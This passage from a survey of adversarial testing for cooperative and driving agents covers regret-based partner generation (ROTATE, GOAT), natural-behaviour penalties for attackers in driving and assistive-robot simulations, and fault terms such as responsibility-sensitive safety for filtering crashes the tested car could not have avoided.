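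*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) identifies another gap. A robot cook might work well but stop for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. The robot can be a best response to its ideal partner, which always keeps its distance. A victim that comes close even once cannot recover. The robot is rational in Lauffer and colleagues' sense, yet it sabotages the game in positions that its ideal partner would never reach.

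Partner-play regularisation also helps here. If the attacker is rewarded even slightly for playing with the victim, stopping whenever the victim approaches loses it some of that reward and gains it nothing with the manipulator. Wang, Rahman and colleagues address the gap in the objective itself by requiring the attacker to remain a competent partner from every position that comes up in training, meaning that some partner could still score well with it from that position.

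Their method, ROTATE, alternates between two tasks. It trains a new partner to expose the current agent's weaknesses, then trains the agent with all the partners found so far. If the method gives equal weight to positions reached with the agent and positions reached with the new partner's best response, the partner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\,2\,\big(V^*(s) - V_\nu(s)\big) + \Lambda\, V^*(s)\,\big].$$

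$V^*(s)$ is the score that the best possible partner could get with the attacker from position $s$, and $V_\nu(s)$ is the score that the agent under attack gets. The first part is regret, measured from many positions instead of only from the start. The second part rewards competence, and $\Lambda$ sets its importance. An attacking robot that stops permanently makes $V^*(s)$ and $V_\nu(s)$ equally low, so from that position it earns no regret and loses the competence reward.

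Wang, Rahman and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the competence of a partner that maximises this objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[V^*(s)] \ \ge\ \frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda + 2}\, R_{\max} + \frac{2}{\Lambda + 2}\, R_{\min}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest average competence that any partner could have, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest average score that any partner could hold the agent to. The guarantee is halfway from $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$ at $\Lambda = 2$, and nine tenths of the way at $\Lambda = 18$. It applies to an average over positions, so a partner could still sabotage a few rare ones.

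One test of the idea used a five-step game where two players each choose heads, tails or sabotage. Matching on heads or tails earns the team 1, a mismatch earns 0, and sabotage by either player earns −1 and ends the game. The game has 341 possible histories after which a player has to choose. A partner trained to maximise regret only from the start of the game chose sabotage with near certainty after more than a third of these histories, whereas ROTATE's partner almost never did.

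The robot cook also shows why Wang, Rahman and colleagues define sabotage by the objective rather than the behaviour. A designer might have built the robot to stop near people for safety, or an attacker might have trained it to stop because that hurts the victim, and the robot would behave identically in both cases. For a tester, however, the cause may matter less than whether such robots exist. If a warehouse uses machines that stop near people, a victim that keeps triggering the stop has a serious weakness, even though no single step after the stop could save the game.

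### Partners that are not rational

The rationality requirement can also exclude partners that a victim ought to handle. In another of Lauffer and colleagues' small games, one of the attacker's actions earns the team 1 whatever the victim does. Two others earn 0.9 if the victim chooses the matching action and 0 if it doesn't. Neither of these is a best response, so a constrained attacker always plays the safe action and the victim looks flawless. But a real partner might habitually play one of the 0.9 actions, and a victim that failed to match it would earn 0. ROTATE's standard could include this partner, because someone can do well with it. Human partners are rarely optimal, and some researchers restrict attackers to behaviour that is human-like rather than rational.

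A real partner may also be malicious or broken, so the plain attack is a relevant test, although a low score may reflect the task more than the victim. In Asymmetric Advantages, an Overcooked layout where each cook has everything needed to work alone, a saboteur can do only limited damage, and a good victim can learn to manage without help. Wang, Rahman and colleagues compared ROTATE with several other training methods, including one that generates partners purely to minimise the agent's score. That method produced the best agent in Asymmetric Advantages but the worst in two tasks where nobody can succeed alone, Forced Coordination and a foraging game. ROTATE came first in the other five tasks. Whether a plain attack is informative therefore depends on how much the victim could achieve without its partner.

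*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of language models on survival exercises in which they rank items by importance. When one member started with the worst possible ranking and was told to sabotage the result, the teams' performance fell very little. The paper suggests that discussion dilutes any one member's opinion, which also stops the teams from making full use of an expert. Discussion would not protect a team in a two-cook kitchen, where a saboteur can block the only plate dispenser.

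The constrained methods also require a lot of computation. Lauffer and colleagues report that training with adversarial diversity takes about twice as long as training without it, because it doubles the number of agents, and that adding manipulators makes it another three times slower. The gradients through the attacker's learning steps are noisy, so training needs large batches of games. The slowdown grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, not with the size of the game. ROTATE instead needs extra computation because it trains each new partner and that partner's best response from scratch.

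*JaxAHT* (September 2026), a software library for training agents to work with strangers, includes a larger comparison that gives mixed support for using adversarial search at all. Its benchmark trains comparable methods for the same number of steps and tunes each one separately. ROTATE, CoMeDi and fictitious co-play did best overall, but none was best everywhere. Fictitious co-play is simpler than the other two and has no adversarial objective. It collects partners from separate training runs and adds earlier, less skilled versions of each. CoMeDi's good result also suggests that a method can provide useful practice even if it produces saboteurs in some games. The benchmark did not include rational policy gradient.

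The same study found a problem for any attack that relies on regret. Researchers usually estimate the best possible score with a given partner by training an agent with that partner alone. In the benchmark, agents trained with many different partners sometimes beat this estimate when paired with a partner they had never encountered. An estimate that is too low understates the victim's regret and can make a difficult but competent partner look like a saboteur with whom no agent could have scored well.

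## Rewarding the attacker for natural behaviour

The rationality requirement of Lauffer and colleagues keeps an attacker from sabotaging a task it shares with the victim. Researchers who test self-driving cars and household robots face a similar problem, because an attacker rewarded only for the victim's failures may simply ram the car. Many add a natural-play term, which also rewards the attacker for ordinary or plausible behaviour. The attacker then finds failures that are more relevant to everyday use, but it can miss weaknesses that a hostile opponent would exploit.

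### Four meanings of "natural"

Researchers use "natural" to mean at least four things. Behaviour is *statistically common* if it appears often in records of real games or traffic. It is *self-interested* if it serves the attacker's own goals in the underlying game, which is roughly the rationality requirement. It is *rule-abiding* if it follows the rules of the game or the road, and *human-like* if a person could plausibly act that way, even if few do.

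| Behaviour | Common | Self-interested | Rule-abiding | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goalkeeper lies on the ground and wins | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Go player traps a ring of stones | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A driver tailgates to hurry the car ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A driver falls asleep and drifts into the next lane | No | No | No | Yes |

Rewarding one property of natural behaviour may not produce the others. A penalty for departing from recorded Go games would have discouraged the ring attack on KataGo, although people later learned to play it. A reward for self-interest would rule out sleeping drivers, though a self-driving car may well meet one.

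Some papers use "natural" to describe what the victim sees, not what the attacker does. Gleave and colleagues call their victims' observations natural because the attackers do not edit them. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, also apply the term to observations of an attacking car that learned to steer off the road most of the time while crossing a junction. The tested cars' camera images are unaltered, but few people drive that way.

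### Putting a price on unnatural behaviour

Most natural-play terms fit one general form. The attacker maximises

$$J(\pi_\alpha) = W(\pi_\alpha) - \lambda\, U(\pi_\alpha),$$

where $W$ is its success rate against the victim, $U$ measures how unnatural its behaviour is, and the researcher chooses the weight $\lambda$.

Suppose attack A wins 90% of games with an unnaturalness of 0.6, and attack B wins 60% with an unnaturalness of 0.1. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the unnaturalness penalty, their scores are $0.9 - 0.6\lambda$ and $0.6 - 0.1\lambda$. A scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 0.6, and B scores higher when it is above 0.6. Raising the weight past 0.6 therefore lowers the victim's reported failure rate from 90% to 60%, even though the victim hasn't changed.

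A researcher can instead set a hard limit and allow only attackers with $U(\pi_\alpha) \le \delta$. If $N$ is the set of permitted attackers and $\Pi$ the set of all attackers, then

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha \in N} W(\pi_\alpha) \le \max_{\pi_\alpha \in \Pi} W(\pi_\alpha),$$

because every attacker in $N$ is also in $\Pi$. A perfect search among fewer attackers can therefore only find a milder worst case or the same one. The same is true of a penalty, since no attack wins more often than the one that maximises $W$ alone. Real searches are imperfect, so a restricted search sometimes finds a stronger attack than an unrestricted one did, but the unrestricted search could have found it too.

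A penalty and a limit can also select different attacks. If an attack C wins 70% of games with an unnaturalness of 0.4, a limit of 0.5 excludes A and selects C. No penalty weight $\lambda$ selects C, because A scores higher than C whenever $\lambda$ is below 1, and B scores higher than C whenever $\lambda$ is above one third. A penalty lets an attacker make up for strange behaviour with more wins, but a limit excludes any attack that exceeds it, however often that attack wins.

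*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated robot arm that scratches a seated person's itch, where only the person knows the location of the itch. The attacker controls the person. The paper starts with a hard limit on how far the attacker's motion may depart from a reference person's, converts it into a penalty, and trains attackers with many different penalty weights instead of choosing one. A second network learns to tell the attacker's motion from the reference person's, and its output measures naturalness. The motion often changes abruptly as the weight increases, so the algorithm tries more weights around the largest jump. It then plots the harm each attacker does against the naturalness of its motion. A smaller area under the curve means a more robust robot.

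The robots had succeeded almost every time with the person they trained with, but the attackers found many fairly natural motions that made them fail. A study by He and colleagues compared these attackers with eight novices using the robot in virtual reality, and with one of the researchers, who tried to make it fail. At the same level of naturalness, the trained attackers did more harm than the people. The researcher also found it easier to break the robot with the larger area under the curve. These studies are small, but they suggest that the curve measures real vulnerability.

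The comparison of training methods is more doubtful. Czempin and Gleave's method of training with many partners reduced the area from 0.630 to 0.584, but lowered the robot's success rate with ordinary simulated people from 100% to 83%. Retraining on the failures the attackers found reduced the area to 0.473 without lowering the success rate. But the retrained robot had an advantage, because the same method produced both its practice partners and its test. The reference person was also simulated, so "natural" here means similar to another program's behaviour.

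A tester could also limit how often the attacker is free to be hostile. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adapts the *restricted Nash response*, a 2007 technique in which the opponent must follow a given model with probability $p$ and may otherwise play as it likes. Suppose an attacker wins 90% of games when it plays freely and 20% when it imitates ordinary players. With $p = 0.8$, it wins $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 34\%$ of games. This makes hostile behaviour rarer but no milder, which would suit a tester who can estimate how many opponents are hostile.

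### FailMaker and the cars with their own goals

An early driving study used self-interest as its standard of naturalness. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simulated car that followed fixed rules. It tracked a set path and moved away from any car that came too close. The cars around it learned by reinforcement learning, and car $i$ received the reward

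$$r_i = \hat r_i + \alpha\, \bar r_i.$$

The attackers received the personal reward $\hat r_i$ for staying in the centre of the road and driving fast. They received the adversarial reward $\bar r_i$ when the tested car had an accident or arrived very late, and $\alpha$ set the importance of this second reward. Wachi considers a situation unnatural if the attackers lose a lot of personal reward in it.

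Whether the personal reward prevents ramming depends on $\alpha$ and on what else the attacker has learned. Suppose ramming always makes the tested car fail but lowers the attacker's personal reward by $c$, while a subtler manoeuvre doesn't lower it and works with probability $q$. Ramming earns $\alpha - c$ and the manoeuvre earns $q\alpha$ on average, so ramming earns more when $\alpha(1 - q) > c$. If $c = 1$ and the manoeuvre works half the time, ramming is the better choice only when $\alpha$ is above 2. If the manoeuvre works one time in ten, that threshold falls to about 1.1.

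Subtle manoeuvres are hard to learn because the tested car rarely fails and the attackers find out only at the end of the episode. Wachi's method, FailMaker, therefore identifies the cars that contributed to each failure. It reruns the episode with the tested car and one other car at a time. If the tested car still fails, the other car could have caused the failure alone. The method then tries pairs of the remaining cars, and larger groups if necessary. Ten cars could require 10 reruns with single cars and 45 with pairs. To limit the reruns, Wachi recommends stopping at small groups, since most accidents involve few cars.

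FailMaker then divides the adversarial reward among the steps of the episode in proportion to $\exp(-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the attacker's distance from the tested car. With $\beta = 2$, the value used in a simpler test without realistic cars, a step at distance 0.5 receives about 2.7 times as much reward as a step at distance 1. The method also stores failed and successful episodes separately and draws a set share of the training data from each, so that the more common successes do not dominate the training data.

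The table shows the percentage of 1,000 driving episodes in which each car failed.

| Training of the other cars | Tested car, one other car present | The other car | Tested car, two other cars present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Both rewards | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Both, with the reward divided among steps | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 |
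| The same, with contributors identified | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 |
| FailMaker, with separate storage as well | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 |

The pure attackers nearly always made the target fail, but they failed themselves in 98% of episodes. Wachi considers target failures caused this way useless, because a car will surely fail if several others try to hit it.

FailMaker's attackers had both kinds of reward and caused failures in 78% of episodes. Attackers with the same kinds of reward but no help in learning caused hardly more failures than non-attacking cars. A tester who used only these attackers might have wrongly concluded that the tested car was safe among self-interested drivers.

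When there was only one other car, identifying contributors still raised the tested car's failure rate from 42% to 66%. This is hard to explain, because that car was the only possible contributor. The reruns may have filtered out failures that happened by chance, or the difference may come from variation between training runs.

Wachi measures naturalness by how often the attackers themselves fail, which is close to what the personal reward already penalises. Their low failure rates show that the attackers learned to protect themselves, but they might still have driven in ways no person would.

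Even so, the failures can be useful. In one example, the tested car hits a rock while the attacker touches nothing. The tested car's rules required it to keep its distance from nearby cars, so it probably moved away from the attacker and into the rock. Unlike a crash caused by ramming, this one suggests a repair a programmer could make. The car could check for obstacles before it moves aside.

### Attackers trained on human driving

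Later researchers compared attackers with records of real traffic. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) first trained a network to imitate human drivers. The attacker then earned one reward for approaching and hitting the tested car, and another for choosing actions with probabilities similar to that network's.

Across 2,000 simulations based on highway recordings, the natural-play term reduced collisions with the tested car from 63% of runs to 42%, and the average naturalness reward rose from 0.25 to 0.81 out of 1. The researchers sorted the collisions into ten types. Three were counter-intuitive, such as two cars hitting each other rear to rear, and these three types disappeared when the attacker had the natural-play term.

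The attacker still drove very differently from an ordinary driver. It accelerated at up to 6.25 metres per second squared, three times the maximum of the normal simulated cars (2.08) and enough to reach 100 km/h in under four and a half seconds. The tested car was a simple model of a driver, so the remaining collisions provide little evidence about any real self-driving system.

The reference data caused another problem because the researchers left out runs that ended early, for example in a collision. The imitator therefore learned from drivers who did not crash. Ordinary driving records have the same gap because crashes are rare. An attacker that stays close to such data learns to resemble safe drivers, although the test is supposed to show what happens when someone drives unsafely.

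Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, addressed this with surveillance videos of real accidents. They chose roughly 144 scenes from about 1,000 videos, excluding collisions that nobody could have avoided, and reconstructed the paths of 385 road users. They trained a network on these paths, and on a much larger set of ordinary driving, to recognise unsafe behaviour. They then used it to choose which of several possible paths an attacking car should take.

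The accident data suggest that many attackers are unrealistic, because a collision reward encourages them to steer towards their victims, while people in real accidents often fail to react. Of the 117 manoeuvres that Stoler and colleagues labelled as unsafe, 83 were failures to act, such as not braking. Cars trained with the crash-based attackers had a success rate 9.2% higher on average across seven tests. This supports using the method for training, but it does not show how often the trained cars would crash on real roads.

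A penalty for departing from reference data makes an attacker only as natural as the data. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) uses nearly the same penalty to keep a driving attacker close to an expert policy, but that expert learned from the paths of earlier attackers. The penalty therefore helps the attacker learn to attack and does not make it drive like a person.

### How much realism costs

*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a recurring trade-off in which attackers that pursue only collisions behave unrealistically, but strict realism constraints can weaken the attack. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, measured this trade-off with a method called SAGE. Starting from the same model of ordinary traffic, they trained one model to favour attacking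 and another to favour realism. By averaging the two models' weights in different proportions, a tester can choose how aggressive the attacker is without retraining it.

Nie and colleagues treat the road map differently from the other goals. They argue that a path through a building is impossible, not just less desirable, so during training they rank any path that obeys the map above any path that doesn't. When they removed this rule, the attackers learned to take off-road shortcuts. A weighted penalty helped, but less than the strict ranking. With the strict ranking, nearly 90% of paths obeyed the map. The rest did not, because the ranking only shaped what the attacker learned and did not block forbidden moves.

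The table compares SAGE with CAT, a method that picks paths likely to cause a collision, and with a hand-written attacker. One tested car replayed a recorded journey and could not react, and the other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning.

| Attacker | Penalty for unrealistic behaviour | Success against the replayed car | Success against the car that reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, least aggressive | 0.33 | 16% | 11% |
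| SAGE, halfway | 0.48 | 50% | 14% |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 1.43 | 76% | 28% |
| CAT | 8.94 | 95% | 30% |
| Hand-written attacker | 2.80 | 100% | 66% |

Raising the attacker's aggressiveness from the lowest setting to the halfway one increases its success rate by 34 percentage points against the replayed car but by only 2 against the car that reacts. A slightly aggressive driver is evidently dangerous mainly to a car that can't get out of the way. Success against the replayed car measures the attacker's aim, because even an excellent driver would crash if it could not react.

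Against the car that reacts, SAGE's most aggressive setting succeeded almost as often as CAT and behaved far more realistically. The hand-written attacker succeeded more than twice as often as either, but its score on a separate penalty for implausible motion was 114, compared with 2.5 for SAGE. The hand-written attacker's victims may have failed because it moved in ways no real car could.

An attacker can do well on one measure of realism and poorly on another. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) reports how often the attacking car leaves the road and how far its speeds and accelerations depart from recorded traffic. The first measures whether the car follows the rules, and the second whether its movements are common. In Nie and colleagues' tests with the replayed car, CAT's speeds and accelerations were closer to real traffic than those of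 the most aggressive SAGE attacker, but its penalty for crossing lines was about eight times as high. *Adv-BMT* (2025) reports more successful attacks than competing methods but slightly less realistic speeds and accelerations.

A better choice of attacker can improve both realism and success. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from a safe traffic scene and look for the one car whose behaviour is keeping it safe, such as a car waiting at a junction. Where paths cross, they give each car the score

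$$\frac{v}{\Delta t + 0.5},$$

where $v$ is its speed relative to the tested car and $\Delta t$ is the estimated gap between their arrivals at the crossing point. A car with a relative speed of 10 metres per second that would arrive 1.5 seconds apart scores 5, while one that would arrive 4.5 seconds apart scores 2. The method then changes the path of the highest-scoring car so that it arrives at the same time as the tested car. A model of ordinary traffic controls how the other cars respond.

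In longer simulations, this produced a collision rate of 22.7%, compared with 12.3% for the best rival method. The cars also stayed closer to their recorded paths, with an average error of 1.88 compared with 2.09. A realistic attacker could therefore cause more collisions than the rival method had found. But an attacking car that stops waiting at a junction may be breaking the law, so a higher collision rate doesn't mean that the tested car drove badly.

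*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) also steers a frozen traffic model towards danger. It records how often the cars collide, how fast they hit each other, and how often the impact comes from behind, which describes the failures better than a collision rate alone.

### Partners from a generative model

In a cooperative game, a generative model can limit which partners the attacker may imitate. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to Overcooked with a method called GOAT. Its generative model compresses the recorded play of many cooks into short lists of numbers, and can turn any such list back into a cook. The attacker chooses the numbers but cannot change the model, so it is limited to ways of playing that the model can produce.

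The recorded cooks were simulated agents, so GOAT's limit requires its partners to resemble cooperative programs but does not ensure that they behave like humans. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), on which GOAT builds, also trained a generative model on human play.

Even this limit did not stop the attacker from choosing useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded it only for a low team score, it found cooks that stood still in a corner. They therefore rewarded it for an estimate of regret,

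$$V(\pi_P, \pi_P) - V(\pi_P, \pi_\nu),$$

where the first term is the score of the generated partner $\pi_P$ with a copy of itself and the second is its score with the victim. A motionless cook scores 0 with both, so it earns the attacker nothing, like the impossible mazes of Dennis and colleagues. In the layout where Chaudhary and colleagues compared the two rewards, victims trained against the regret-seeking attacker performed better.

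The estimate can miss some of the victim's failures, because a partner's best teammate is not always a copy of itself. A cook that only plates and delivers soup would score nothing with its copy but might do very well with a teammate that makes the soup. Its estimated regret could never be positive, so the attacker has no incentive to choose it, even if the victim cannot work with it.

Chaudhary and colleagues then tested the trained victims with 40 people, each of whom played with agents from six training methods. In the harder of two kitchens, where the players could make different soups, GOAT's agent scored 38% more than the previous best. In the other kitchen the difference was not significant, possibly because both agents were close to the maximum score. This test is better evidence of usefulness than a realism score because the agents played with real people, but it doesn't show how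 the victim would cope with a person who wanted it to fail.

### Why a hostile opponent need not be natural

A hostile opponent need not behave naturally. It can lie down in goal against a penalty-taking robot, or play moves against a Go program that no strong player would choose. A reward term for natural play discourages both tactics. It may also steer the attacker away from the victim's worst weaknesses, since a victim has usually had the least practice against strange behaviour.

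He et al. give little weight to purely hostile behaviour because people are unlikely to show it towards an assistive robot. This assumption is reasonable for a patient who wants an itch scratched, but less convincing for a car on a public road or a program that people compete against for money.

The usual reply is that testing for ordinary use and testing for attack have different purposes. Suppose one behaviour occurs on one journey in 100,000 and makes a car fail 90% of the time, while another occurs on one journey in 100 and makes it fail 5% of the time. The second causes about 55 times as many failures in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who can choose between them will pick the first. Nie and colleagues similarly write that stress tests may need very extreme scenarios, while a car in training needs challenging but realistic ones.

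The training results for SAGE suggest that practising against an implausible, hand-written attacker makes cars too cautious. When tested against SAGE's attackers, cars trained against the hand-written attacker crashed about as often as those trained with SAGE (33% and 31% of the time). But they completed only 50% of their routes on average, compared with 69%, and drove a third more slowly.

The two purposes still overlap. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) notes that ordinary driving often does not expose a car to dangerous events, so even a test for everyday use needs some adversarial search. Gleave and colleagues argue that adversarial policies can reveal unexpected failures even where nobody is hostile. People also change their behaviour, as Go players did when they copied the ring attack.

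Rewarding the attacker for natural behaviour is a sound way to estimate everyday failures, but a policy's good result under this reward is not evidence that it is secure against an opponent who is trying to win. Where hostile opponents are possible, a tester should also report what an unrestricted attacker achieved. The reward also doesn't account for fault, which needs a separate term. For example, a driver who falls asleep and drifts into oncoming traffic is behaving in a human-like way, but the car in the other lane may have had no way to avoid the crash.

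## Filtering out failures the victim could not have avoided

In one simulated test, a self-driving car stops well before a crosswalk and a pedestrian walks into the car. The test counts this as a failure, although the car did nothing wrong. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that an automated search for failures kept returning cases like this. A natural-play term might not remove them, because distracted people do walk into stopped cars. Corso and colleagues instead tried a fault term, which gave the attacker credit only for collisions where the car had driven improperly.

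### Why the search settles on blameless crashes

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Researchers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a car approaching a crosswalk. The attacker controls both the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. At each step it receives

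$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,D & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at any other step.} \end{cases}$$

$D$ is the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. $M$ measures how far the attacker's accelerations and sensor errors are from their averages, relative to how much they usually vary. The average pedestrian holds a steady course and the average sensor error is zero, so the attacker receives almost no penalty for ordinary walking. Corso and colleagues used the same reward with $M$ in place of the logarithm.

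The large penalty makes any collision better than none, and the small penalties favour the most likely collision. Neither kind of penalty depends on how the car drove. Suppose the small penalties add up to −20 for making a pedestrian walk into a stopped car, and −60 for making the car hit a pedestrian through a series of large sensor errors. If the pedestrian ends up 2 metres from the car without a collision, the attacker gets about −12,000. The attacker will therefore learn to make the pedestrian walk into the stopped car.

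### Counting only improper driving

To decide when a car is at fault, Corso and colleagues used responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. Its central rule is to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop in time even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. For two vehicles moving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

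$$d = \left[ v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1 + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+ .$$

The rear vehicle travels at speed $v_1$ and the front one at $v_2$. The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers during its response time $\rho$ if it accelerates at the maximum allowed rate $a$. The third is the distance it then needs to stop if it brakes at $b_{\min}$, the least braking the rules require. The last is the front vehicle's stopping distance at its hardest braking, $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

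Corso and colleagues set the response time to 0 and both braking rates to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. With these values, a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second (about 40 km/h) is too close to a stationary pedestrian within 9 metres. With a response time of one second and their limit on acceleration, the threshold would be 22 metres.

A similar formula applies to the sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. If the distance ahead was the last to become too short, the driver must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after the response time. If the sideways distance was the last, the driver must stop moving towards the other party. A driver who fails to make the required response is responsible for any crash that follows.

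Corso and colleagues applied these rules to every time step and calculated $f$, the fraction of steps in which the car drove improperly. A collision counted as a success for the attacker only if $f$ was above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the attacker received the large final penalty, as if it had missed the car. The researchers also replaced the distance $D$ in that penalty with $f$ to guide the attacker towards situations in which the car drove improperly. In the published formula, however, more improper driving makes the penalty larger, which would do the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint.

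They trained one attacker with each reward in a scene with a single pedestrian, ran each attacker 1,000 times, and examined the runs that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of these runs. With the fault term, the car drove improperly at some point in all of them, and in most it did so for more than 25% of the time steps.

In one run with the fault term, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it. Corso and colleagues consider the car clearly at fault, but they trace the failure to sensor noise, which the attacker controlled. They applied RSS using the pedestrian's true position, while the car had only false readings. A driver with the same readings might have made the same mistake. Rerunning the crash with accurate sensors would show whether the car's decisions contributed to it.

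The fault term may also have filtered out a real flaw. In a typical crash found with the original reward, a pedestrian walks into the side of the car as it drives past. Under RSS, the car is not at fault because it was not moving sideways, but the crash happens at a crosswalk, where a careful driver might have stopped. Koren and colleagues had acknowledged that their version of this driving program was unsafe because it ignored pedestrians who had not yet entered the road. Corso and colleagues used only the RSS rules about distance, which do not cover failing to give way at a crossing.

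### Paying for failures unlike earlier ones

The original search also returned the same failure again and again. In a second experiment, Corso and colleagues therefore added a *dissimilarity reward*, which pays more for a failure the less its path resembles those of earlier failures. They divided each path into $n$ segments and compared the centres of matching segments:

$$D(\tau, \tau') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert c_j - c'_j \rVert .$$

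Here $c_j$ and $c'_j$ are the centres of segment $j$ on paths $\tau$ and $\tau'$. For example, two parallel paths 3 metres apart have a dissimilarity of 3. The attacker's reward for a new failure was proportional to its average dissimilarity from the best failures found so far.

The scene now had two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the crosswalk. The lead car failed if it came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. Each search ran for the same number of iterations and returned 25 failures.

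| Kind of failure | Original reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Between car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Between car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Between the two cars | 0 | 6 |

The new failures are useful to an engineer. In some, the lead car brakes too weakly for a pedestrian on the crossing, and in others the second car follows too closely. But the pedestrian was still at fault in 15 of the 25 failures, because the reward is given for an unfamiliar path regardless of blame, so a pedestrian who walks into the stopped car from the other side would also receive it. Corso and colleagues suggested combining this reward with the fault term but did not test this. Both experiments were very small, with one crosswalk and one simple driving program.

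### Who hit whom

Later researchers tried fault terms and similar filters on busier roads. *AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses distances derived from RSS to divide the road ahead of the tested car into three zones. In the nearest zone, the car cannot avoid a crash even if it brakes fully at once. In the middle zone, it can stop if it reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes fully. In the farthest zone, gentle braking is enough. The attacker's reward favours the middle zone.

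In 1,000 highway simulations, this attacker caused 287 collisions, and in 270 of them (94.1%) the tested car drove into another vehicle. An attacker rewarded for a short time to collision caused 290 collisions, and the tested car drove into another vehicle in 222 of them (76.6%). The choice of reward hardly affected the number of collisions but strongly affected which kind the attacker found.

Who drove into whom is weak evidence of fault in the 270 collisions that Yang and colleagues call valid. In 232 of them, another vehicle had changed lanes in front of the tested car. In such crashes, the impact came an average of only 0.75 seconds after that vehicle touched the lane line. A car that takes 0.3 seconds to react has 0.45 seconds left to brake. At the maximum braking that Yang and colleagues assume, 4 metres per second squared, it can slow by only 1.8 metres per second in that time. Many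 of the 270 crashes may therefore have been unavoidable by the time the other vehicle touched the line.

### Replaying the crash with a careful driver

Replaying a crash with a different driver makes it easier to judge whether the crash was avoidable. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, keep the attacker's path fixed and replace the tested car with a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard from a United Nations regulation. They hold the tested car responsible only if this reference driver would have avoided the crash.

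Of the three reference drivers, one brakes harder as the danger grows, one comes from a Japanese safety guideline, and one follows RSS. The table shows the percentage of each attacker's collisions for which the tested car was responsible. STRIVE and SafeSim are earlier attack methods, and the interception attacker follows a hand-written rule.

| Attacker | Gradual braking | Japanese model | RSS |
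|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| SafeSim | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Interception | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, city streets | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, highways | 76.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues, roundabouts | 57.5 | 52.0 | 70.7 |

By the first standard, more than nine in ten of STRIVE's collisions provide little information about the tested car. In the city tests of Xiao and colleagues' attacker, all three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. Under RSS, the tested car is at fault more often than under the other two references in this attacker's collisions, but less often in the interception attacker's.

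Xiao and colleagues describe their method as optimising for collisions that are the tested car's responsibility. But the training reward they report encourages the attacker to approach and hit the car, and has no term for fault. The high percentages must therefore come largely from how the attacker chooses and makes its moves. When the researchers gave the attacker a simpler model of motion, the share under the first standard fell from 88.7% to 45.2%.

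All three reference drivers follow the tested car's recorded path and can only brake, so the method may count a crash as unavoidable even if steering would have prevented it. Xiao and colleagues suggest this partly explains the lower percentages at roundabouts, where vehicles often approach from the side.

### Rewarding crashes that physics allows a driver to avoid

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) include avoidability in the attacker's training in *ScenePilot*. They consider the usual RSS distances too cautious for this because those distances would exclude many near-crashes that a driver could still escape. Their version assumes that the tested car reacts instantly, brakes as hard as physically possible, and can also steer. When a crash is unavoidable or about to become so, training pushes the attacker to leave the car a way out. Otherwise, it pushes the attacker to create danger.

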